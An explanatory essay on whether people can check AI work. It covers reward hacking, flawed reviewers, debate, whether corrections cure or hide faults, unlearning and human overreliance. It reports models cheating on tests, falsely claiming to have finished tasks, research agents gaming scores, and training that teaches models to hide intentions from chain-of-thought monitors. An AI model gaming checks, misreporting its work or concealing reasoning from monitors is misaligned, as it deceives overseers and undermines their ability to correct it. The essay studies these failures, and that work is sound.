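Models can also pass a test by cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours when attempts involving cheating counted as failures to over 270 hours when they counted as successes. The estimate therefore depended heavily on a judgement about what counts as doing the task, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

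### Learning to please the checker

A checker is only useful if it passes right answers much more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a checker, which could be a person or a program, passes 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Suppose the model then learns to please the checker, so that 80% of its wrong answers pass. Here are the results for 1,000 answers:

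| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed (of 900) | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong answers passed (of 100) | 20 | 80 |
| All answers passed | 875 | 935 |
| Chance that a passed answer is right | 97.7% | 91.4% |

With the check, the manager gets 91.4%, only slightly more than the 90% they would get without it. The company may not notice, because the share of answers that pass has risen from 87.5% to 93.5%, which looks like progress.

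If developers reward a model whenever a reviewer approves of its answer, they also reward the mistakes the reviewer misses. The model can then learn to make such mistakes without any intention to deceive. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier post by Leike, calls this the main problem with leaving alignment research to AI systems. Leike agrees that people can optimize too hard for any measure of quality, but thinks imperfect measures stay useful for a while.

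Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why reviewers may find an AI system's mistakes harder to catch:

- Training on human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that people don't notice.
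- The mistakes may be unlike human ones. An AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", and so reveal to the model under test that it is taking a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.
- The system may rely on arguments that no person can follow.
- Copies of one model share their weights and training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

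Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers will have to hurry. They cite signs of trouble in existing models from developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can now catch most such mistakes fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder, but they don't measure how fast.

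Combining several checks helps less when they share mistakes. In the example above, a second checker of the same quality would raise the chance that a passed answer is right from 97.7% to 99.5% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it passed exactly the same answers as the first, the chance would stay at 97.7%.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the claim that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. As a rough illustration, suppose that before reading the papers we put the chance that the system is unsafe in this way at 20%. Each paper reports an experiment that a safe system always passes and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the system passes all ten and the results are independent, the remaining risk is about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption about how such systems behave. If that assumption has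 a 10% chance of being false, and an unsafe system passes every experiment when it is false, the remaining risk is about 1 in 41. A reviewer who treats the results as independent could therefore find no mistake in any paper and still underestimate the risk about a hundredfold.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes bad judgements. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, but they gave it up after new experiments and theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on such corrections, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This is much less of a problem for contracts, where a wrongful notice might be expensive but other companies could learn from it.

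Leike is more optimistic. In a later post, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that experts will be able to read and understand the work of an AI that does research at human level, since it is their own field. He also suggests having the models replicate their most interesting results many times. A commenter objects that a research project involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can check them all. Replication by the same model would catch accidental errors, but it would probably repeat any mistake the model makes consistently.

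### Debate and AI-assisted review

A model can help people check answers. In one OpenAI experiment that Leike described in 2022, people who had a model's criticisms of a text found 50% more flaws than they would have without help. The task wasn't hard for people, and the model wasn't better at it than they were. The figure also leaves out the time they spent on wrong criticisms, and Masimov and colleagues got many false alarms when they checked medical answers against guidelines.

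In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. In the manager's case, one system cites the notice clause to argue that she may leave, and the other cites the annex to argue that she may not. The manager reads the annex and decides, without having to read the rest of the contract.

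Debate thus lets a judge quickly check whether this annex is an exception, instead of slowly checking that the contract contains none. It works if an opponent can usually find the flaw in a wrong answer and show it to the judge, as the commenter on deceptive code expects. The judge is essential, since debate without one did worse than a majority vote in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

Irving also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Bowkis, which describes two weaknesses of debate. First, the small question at the end of a debate may still need judgement. If the systems disagree about how a court would read an ambiguous annex, the manager is hardly better off. Breaking up the problem helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and nobody has established how often that is true in alignment research.

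The second weakness is in putting the parts back together. A deductive argument fails if a single step is false. A safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share assumptions, as in the example of the ten papers, and debate has no good way to weigh them together. The debaters may also share a blind spot. If both come from the same model and it tends to overlook annexes, neither will mention this one.

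Carlsmith doubts that debate can make up for a very large gap in knowledge. A team of average online workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, however many debates they listened to. He thinks it should be much easier for top experts to evaluate work at their own level.

Results so far have been mixed at best. Leike reported in 2026 that his team had spent much of the previous year looking for better ways to supervise hard tasks without clear criteria, and had made little progress. Their best guess was that the tasks they had known answers for did not benefit from reasoning. If so, the tests may have been unsuitable, and the failure is only weak evidence against the methods.

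### An experiment that could settle it

To measure how well people check answers, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the model and the reviewers don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for an expert but hard for a layperson, or questions from research completed after the model's training ended. Contract disputes decided in court after that date would also work.

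The experiment could go like this:

1. The model answers 500 questions and gives its reasons. If it is right 90% of the time, about 50 answers are wrong.
2. Reviewers judge each answer in, say, a tenth of the time an expert would need to work it out. Some work alone, some have an AI critic, and some judge a debate.
3. The researchers record the share of wrong answers that each group passes.
4. They train the model on other questions to win the reviewers' approval, then repeat the test with 500 new ones.

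If reviewers still accepted few wrong answers after the training, Leike would be right about questions of this kind. If they accepted many more, even with help from an AI critic or a debate, that would support Wentworth and Bowkis. The result may well differ between fields, so the researchers should include at least one field from each level of Carlsmith's ranking.

A large effect would be easy to see. With 50 wrong answers and a true rate of 20%, the measured rate would usually fall within about 11 points of the truth, so a rise to 80% would clearly not be due to chance. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% with reasonable reliability would take about 1,100 wrong answers in each round, or 11,000 questions.

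This design tests mistakes a model makes while trying to please. To test deliberate concealment, Bowkis and colleagues propose telling one AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers and asking a team of people with AI assistants to find them.

Neither experiment can include questions that nobody can answer yet, because the researchers would have no way to score the reviewers. They could test whether a debate helps a layperson check a lawyer's work, but they would have to infer whether it would also help a lawyer check work that is beyond any lawyer's ability.

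## Does correcting outputs remove the fault or hide it?

When checking turns up wrong answers, people can correct them, and after enough corrections the system may rarely give a wrong answer of that kind. Some would then call the fault cured, because a fault that no longer affects the answers does no harm. Others reply that the corrections removed only the visible mistakes that would have led someone to the fault, and that the fault can still cause different mistakes later.

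Correcting a system's outputs can reduce the harm a fault does and also make the fault harder to find. Suppose a fault spoils one answer in 50, and corrections bring this down to one in 5,000. If the remaining mistakes are no worse than the earlier ones, users suffer a hundredth of the harm. But an auditor who reads 100 random answers now has a 2% chance of seeing the fault, compared with 87% before. The corrections may not be worthwhile if the remaining mistakes are much more serious, or if the fault becomes common again when people start asking different questions.

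Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers who find no way to make an AI system safe at least know they have failed. A correction that removes only the symptoms could instead give them false confidence that the system is safe.

Whether a correction is likely to remove the fault or hide it depends on the kind of correction. A developer can block faulty answers after the model produces them, train the model on corrected answers, or change whatever causes the fault.

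### Google Photos and the label "gorilla"

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using that label at all, and promised longer-term fixes.

WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports a test of Google Photos with 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It could find capuchin monkeys if the user left out the word "monkey", so Google had apparently blocked certain words without changing the image recognition.

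Five years later, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported another test, using 44 images. Google's app still found no gorillas, and it now also missed baboons and orangutans, which it had found in WIRED's test. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

That is a reasonable defence. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and has since left the company, also supported removing the label, at least for a while, because people rarely need to search for a gorilla. It is hard to see what evidence would justify bringing the label back. If the app made this mistake with one photo of a person in a million, it would make 1,000 such mistakes in a billion photos. To show that the rate was even that low, Google would need to test about three million photos without a mistake,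 by the formula used for the manager's contracts.

But the block prevents this mistake whether or not the model behind it has improved. Two former employees said the mistake happened because Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people. The New York Times reports that Google worked on the technology internally but never let users judge the results. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a related product, it did not name the animal but brought up photos of other gorillas. This suggests that the software could recognise gorillas by then, but it provides little evidence about the original mistake, which involved people.

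Similar mistakes appeared in other Google products. During internal tests of Google's Nest security camera, the software mistook some Black people for animals, and Google rushed to fix this before the release. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 Google's image labelling tagged a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer as "gun". These mistakes came from different systems, so they don't show that Photos still had the fault, but blocking one word in Photos could not prevent them.

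A developer can still see a fault after adding a block, by recording what the model would have answered and counting the mistakes. The manager's company can do the same with its second program, storing the model's original answers to see how often the model still misses an annex.

### Whether a correction carries over

Training on corrected answers changes the model itself. Researchers who study knowledge editing examine how far such a change reaches by changing a single fact in a model and seeing what else changes.

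In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. Afterwards the models gave the new facts correctly 97% to 100% of the time. Shi also asked them two-step questions, such as who is the head of state of that person's country, without letting them write out any working. The models usually got these wrong, even though they knew most of the heads of state. In 25% to 56% of the wrong answers, they just repeated the new fact, such as "Japan".

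The table gives the range across the three models. The last two columns count only facts that the model had right before the training.

| Training | Two-step questions right | Similar facts about other people or things still right | Unrelated facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (questions about the old facts) | 51–54% | – | – |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 30% | 26–42% | 65–83% |
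| The same, plus reasoning exercises | 27–34% | 25–39% | 71–82% |
| Shi's method | 62–71% | 46–66% | 79–92% |

Ordinary training on one fact thus broke 58% to 74% of the similar facts, a far higher harm rate than any output repair described earlier. Shi trained each model very intensively on a single change, so a developer who mixes many corrections with other material may do less damage.

Shi's explanation is that the training teaches the model to output a particular word, while answering a two-step question depends on the numbers the network computes for "that person's country" in its middle layers. In one model, training raised the share of questions in which these numbers were closer to those for the new country than to those for the old one from 23% to only 38%. When Shi overwrote them with the numbers for the new country and changed nothing else, accuracy on a fill-in version of the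 questions rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. This is good evidence that the fault lies in the middle layers, as Shi argues. Shi's own training method moved these numbers, for every question, towards those the network computes when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The work is a single-author preprint. A model that can write out its steps may do better on such questions.

A developer could easily overlook the problem. In the usual test for one of the models, the answer to 241 of the 300 questions was the new fact itself, which the model had been trained to say. Across both kinds of question, the model scored 71% after ordinary training.

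Other editing methods have similar difficulties. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that writes a fact directly into one layer. If that layer comes too late in the network, the new fact is not available where it is needed for the second step of a two-step question. The edited models also tended to answer with the new fact when asked about something else. An improved version raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, roughly from 16% to 32%, but made the edits less specific and the language less natural. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found that edits to GPT-2 models hardly carried over to logically related facts. GPT-2 is very old, and all of these models are small, so current commercial models may do better.

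The manager's worry would be that the vendor trains its model to say she can't leave this contract. The model might then say so whenever somebody asks, but still leave out the supplier's fees when she asks for next year's budget.

### Facts that come back

Developers sometimes want to remove information from a model, such as personal data or dangerous instructions. Unlearning is training meant to do this without building a new model. It appears to have worked when the model stops giving the answer, but further training can show whether the information is actually gone.

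Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, started with a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors until it no longer produced their full names, then trained it on harmless questions. With one unlearning method, training on questions about the ten authors' birthplaces or occupations brought back none of the names, but training on questions about the full names of *other* authors brought the forgotten names back after a few steps.

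No forgotten name appeared in that second set of questions, so the model must have got the names from its own weights. The training had apparently suppressed a way of answering more than it removed the information. In another test, about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text brought back about as much information as text about Harry Potter did.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compares a system that was made to forget certain facts with a second system retrained without them. Both then receive the same further training. If the facts return only in the first system, it had kept them all along. The paper's experiments use a simpler kind of system than a language model, but the comparison would also work for language models if somebody can afford to retrain one.

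Yoon and colleagues got much better results when they paraphrased the questions in many ways before the unlearning. If corrections of any kind all have the same form, the model may learn something about that form. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, likewise found that the choice of examples matters when training small models to produce less toxic text. A smaller set of examples chosen for being unusual did as well as a larger set or better, though random selection was also effective for larger or more robust models. The number of corrections is therefore a poor guide to whether the fault has been removed.

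Training can also hide a fault from anyone who reads the chain of thought. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds a bad intention in its written reasoning, the model can learn to stop stating the intention while still acting on it. As of September 2026, OpenAI kept the chain of thought from the automated graders that score its models' work. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but some indirect pressure may remain, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the graded answers.

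### Repairing a fault with a known cause

A repair is easiest to judge when someone knows the cause of the fault, for instance because they put it there. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) damaged a copy of an open model with 27 billion parameters by overwriting a small block of its weights with random noise. The copy then solved none of 200 maths problems. They gave the undamaged model access to the copy's weights, told it only that some values were corrupt, and blocked all ordinary training. The undamaged model could write code, run the copy on practice problems and compare the results.

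It first guessed that the fault was in the early layers, then tested that guess and found it was wrong. It then measured the copy's tables of weights and found one, in layer 30, with a value 1,397 times the typical size. It capped all unusually large values in that table and 19 others. Accuracy on the 200 problems, which it had not seen, rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

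The model had tested the repair only on written maths problems, but the repaired copy also reached 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy on six sets of image tasks. The repair is therefore unlikely to have suited only the practice problems.

When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged table, accuracy rose to 55.0%. The changes to the other 19 tables had therefore lowered accuracy by 22 points. Even a repair that removes the cause can do harm if it also changes parts that were working.

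This fault was unusually easy to find, though. With noise 30% as strong, accuracy on a set of easy problems had fallen only from 69.8% to 66.7%, so the researchers chose noise strong enough to stand out. A habit that a model picks up in training, like overlooking annexes, is probably spread across many weights of ordinary size.

Fan and colleagues also had the model edit its own weights when nobody had planted a fault in them. The model's main weakness was that many of its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. One answer repeated the same sentence 549 times. In one session, the model's edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6% on practice problems, but only from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 new problems. The length limit was four times as high for the new problems, so the edit had less to fix.

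In later sessions, the software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. Five of the first eight sessions ended without an edit. The best edit shifted one setting by the same amount throughout the network, which raised accuracy on the new problems by 6.6 points. Fewer answers then ran out of space, but the experiment didn't establish why the model fails to stop, so the edit may compensate for the fault more than it fixes it.

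A smaller model in the same family submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show that the edit would make it fail the problems it had been getting right.

### Ten failures and an automated search

Nobody can trace most faults to a particular table of weights. Developers can still search for a training method that changes the behaviour in general, and test it on cases the search did not use. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do this for small open models. Anthropic published the study on its blog in August 2026 under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

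The ten failures were sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the system rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

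The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 40% to 91% has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. The agents had three to five tests per failure, and the system combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the corresponding root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing the behaviour on only one test.

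For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the trained models did better on almost every failure. The auditor test is the most convincing because Chen and colleagues did not use it to choose which method to report, whereas they did use the unseen test.

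They also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rather unfair. People had up to eight hours for one proposal and never saw a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

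We don't know whether these methods removed the causes, because nobody identified any, and many of the methods consisted of training on corrected answers. For example, 98% of the proposals for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own answers that did not give in to the user. Yet the corrections carried over to new cases, unlike most of the edits in Shi's experiments. One likely reason is that the tests were varied. When Chen and colleagues had the agents work towards a single test, the result did not generalise. Larger training sets did not help either.

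This is the best evidence that corrections can come close to removing a fault. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, which is a large gap because unlearning fails under such training. Their approach also needs a test for each failure, so it can't find one that nobody has thought to measure.

The agents sometimes tried to improve the score without improving the model. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of them the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a lucky score, and in 10 it made training data that imitated the format of a test. None of these became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

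In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% in an audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The same kind of audit had guided the search, so the score probably overstates how well the method works. The system did, though, reject data that made the model more likely to detect when it was being tested.

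### Telling a cure from a cover

A developer can learn most from cases kept out of the repair. Suppose the vendor has collected 400 contracts whose annexes the model overlooked. It could train the model on 100 of them and test it on the other 300. If the repaired model gets all 300 right, it probably fails on fewer than 1% of contracts like these. The vendor should also ask questions that depend on the corrected answer, such as one about next year's budget, and questions the model used to get right, including some about contracts that have an annex but no restriction. A model that has merely learned to say "no" whenever it sees an annex would get the 300 contracts right but fail on the ones without a restriction.

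The vendor should then examine the model again after every update and after further training on unrelated material, with any block switched off. Like the company with its own test questions, it should also regularly replace some of the 300 contracts.

To settle the dispute more generally, researchers could plant the same fault in many copies of a model and correct each copy with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 varied examples. They would then give these copies, and others that never had the fault, the same harmless training. Auditors who did not know which copies were which would look for the fault. If correction removes the fault, the repaired copies should do as well as the copies that never had it on questions left out of the repair, and should keep doing so. If correction mostly hides the fault, the auditors would stop finding it well before it stopped causing wrong answers to those questions.

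Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find than faults that models acquire in ordinary training, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with acquired faults. They would then have no copies that never had the fault, unless someone trained the whole model again.

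## Do people notice when an opaque answer is wrong?

Any repair leaves some mistakes behind, and a system with a clean track record can still make a few. Someone who accepts answers because of that record therefore needs to notice when an answer is wrong, or at least when the system has stopped being reliable. Researchers have tested whether people notice, mostly by giving them advice the researchers knew to be wrong.

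Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer when one could have known better. It is called automation bias when it comes from a habit of deferring to machines. Neither is easy to measure. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) counts people as over-reliant whenever they and the AI are both wrong. By that measure, 66.0% of tutors and 75.5% of online workers over-relied on wrong AI labels in a task about tutoring. But some of them would have been wrong without any AI, so we can't tell how many mistakes the advice caused unless we know what people would have answered alone.

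### Talking people out of a right answer

In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, logic and similar subjects, then received advice on five of them. The advice on the first four was always right for some students and always wrong for others. For the fifth, every student received wrong advice on a question they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%.

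Half of the students discussed each question with an AI model for up to five minutes, and half saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant". Some learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| | First four pieces of advice right | First four pieces of advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
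| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned to distrust a bad adviser, though one in five still followed its fifth wrong answer after a conversation. Students without feedback did not learn to distrust it. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one, but they followed both about equally often.

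The 67% is the most worrying figure for anyone who relies on a track record. These students had good evidence that the assistant was reliable, and two thirds of them gave up an answer they were almost sure of when it disagreed. A good record makes it reasonable to defer more, but also makes the first mistake harder to catch. The manager is in a similar position after 300 correct answers, except that she finds out about mistakes late or not at all.

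These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that people find hard, told the model to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make things up. But in the first two experiments they also warned students that the adviser might be wrong, and most students still followed it.

### Following advice one has asked for

Most people ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, and others could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had set the assistant to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

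People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. That figure overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the same tempting answer without the assistant. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, and it shows that people with access to wrong advice got nearly a third fewer puzzles right than people working alone.

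If their behaviour had stayed the same, people in this experiment would have been more accurate with an assistant than without one as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time (14.3 divided by 39.5). The threshold is this low because they were bad at the puzzles. An expert who is usually right without help has more to lose from wrong advice. People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77.0% compared with 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the advice was wrong.

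*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total, who were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. In a later experiment, access to the model cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

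The effect was as strong when the advice appeared without anybody asking for it. People then answered "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% without advice. Many search engines and office programs now show AI answers this way by default. The experiments don't show how often such answers are wrong, because the researchers picked questions to produce wrong answers.

### Doctors and wrong advice

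Experts also follow wrong advice, although less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, so this is another case of people missing mistakes after a run of correct answers.

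Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. After adjustment, this group scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the group given the normal advice. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

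KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's talk announcement, wrongly describes this as a fall relative to unassisted doctors. The comparison group also had advice, which was correct. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice is worse than correct advice, but not that doctors would have done better alone. Better evidence for that comes from a simulated test with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below what participants achieved without recommendations.

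The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a problem for opaque answers, because people will check least where their own judgement is the only safeguard.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help a reader find a flaw in an answer or just make the answer more convincing. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of students were persuaded to give up a right answer after a conversation with the model, compared with 17% after a bare hint. The model's replies were meant to persuade, but the students could also question it, and on balance the extra information misled them.

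Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a better result for explanations. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group working alone and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a single diagnosis.

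Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their other results don't really support this. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with this reasoning, about the same as without it (25.0% to 30.6%). They also followed a diagnosis about equally often whether its explanation was right or wrong. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making radiologists accept more of the correct diagnoses. The advice was also slightly better, since GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Only four diagnoses in the step-by-step group were wrong, so the experiment could not have measured very precisely how often radiologists rejected errors.

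Radiologists missed errors most often with the list of five, following its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Perhaps the list made them feel that somebody had already considered the alternatives, though it might have been expected to encourage doubt.

Earlier work had similar results. According to the research survey in *Is That Clear?* (2026), explanations can make people accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect, without improving the joint performance of the person and the AI. Sources work better because they can help people reject wrong answers. Questions that prompt users to reason about an answer also work better than explanations. But both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

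This difference makes sense because the manager can look up a cited clause much faster than she can redo the legal work behind a paragraph of reasoning. But if she stops reading at that clause, she will miss the annex.

### Displayed confidence

A model could also warn users by stating how sure it is. *Is That Clear?* reports that people rely less on answers phrased with first-person uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". This helps only if the model expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones, because otherwise people become more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike.

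A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To help users decide which answers to check, its confidence must also vary with each answer's chance of being wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and states 90% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from this which answers are more likely to be wrong.

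A model's stated confidence can help people find its wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 300 questions for a lawyer, stating 95% confidence in 200 of the answers and 60% in the other 100. If 10 answers in the first group and 40 in the second are wrong, the stated confidence is accurate, and the lawyer can find 40 of the 50 mistakes by checking only the second group, which is a third of the answers.

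Good public measurements of this kind seem to be lacking for the newest models. Marcoccia and colleagues describe language models in general as reluctant to admit uncertainty, but a company can't tell from that how often its own model would fail to do so on its own questions. The manager's company could ask its model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, then compare these percentages with what the lawyers found. The model's clean record is of little use here, because without mistakes it can't show whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. The company would need harder test questions, including some that the model gets wrong.

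*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial in which doctors see how accurate the model usually is and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The colours can do harm as well as good, because a wrong diagnosis marked as high confidence would probably get less scrutiny than one with no mark.

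### Slowing the user down

Many proposals try to make people think before they accept an answer. According to *Is That Clear?*, such measures can reduce overreliance, but users like them less. If a company lets its staff choose, they may therefore switch the measure off.

The simplest measure is for users to answer before they see the system's answer, so that they at least notice when the two disagree. But this is not enough, because all the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first, and many still gave up a right answer. More time may not be enough either. In Shaw and Nave's study, people who had only 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 74.6% for people without a limit.

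Financial incentives help modestly. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some people 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In one experiment, people with these incentives asked the model for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions and got 17% right, compared with 5.4 questions and 10% right for people without them. That was still worse than the 33% that people with the same incentives but no AI got right.

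The most encouraging result comes from Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the other half rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. The study doesn't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, though the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback matters a lot.

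Feedback is harder to provide than it seems, because somebody has to know the right answer. The manager's company could provide it for old contracts that its lawyers have already read, but not for a proof or a diagnosis that nobody else has checked.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also reject correct advice. When the system is usually right, this can do more damage than overreliance, even if people rarely do it. The table applies the rates from Shaw and Nave's third study to 1,000 consultations with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, assuming that people would behave the same way. The assistant in the study was right much less often.

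| | Without incentives and feedback | With incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected (of 900) | 112 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 80 | 58 |

Without incentives and feedback, people would get more answers wrong by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. A warning that made them reject another 10% of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, would stop 10 wrong answers but lose 90 right ones. Evaluations of any measure against overreliance should therefore report both how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also calls for this and notes that some studies instead measure only whether people and AI together do better than people alone.

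In medicine, AI alone has sometimes done better than doctors who could use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on up to six written cases in an hour. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for doctors with only the usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

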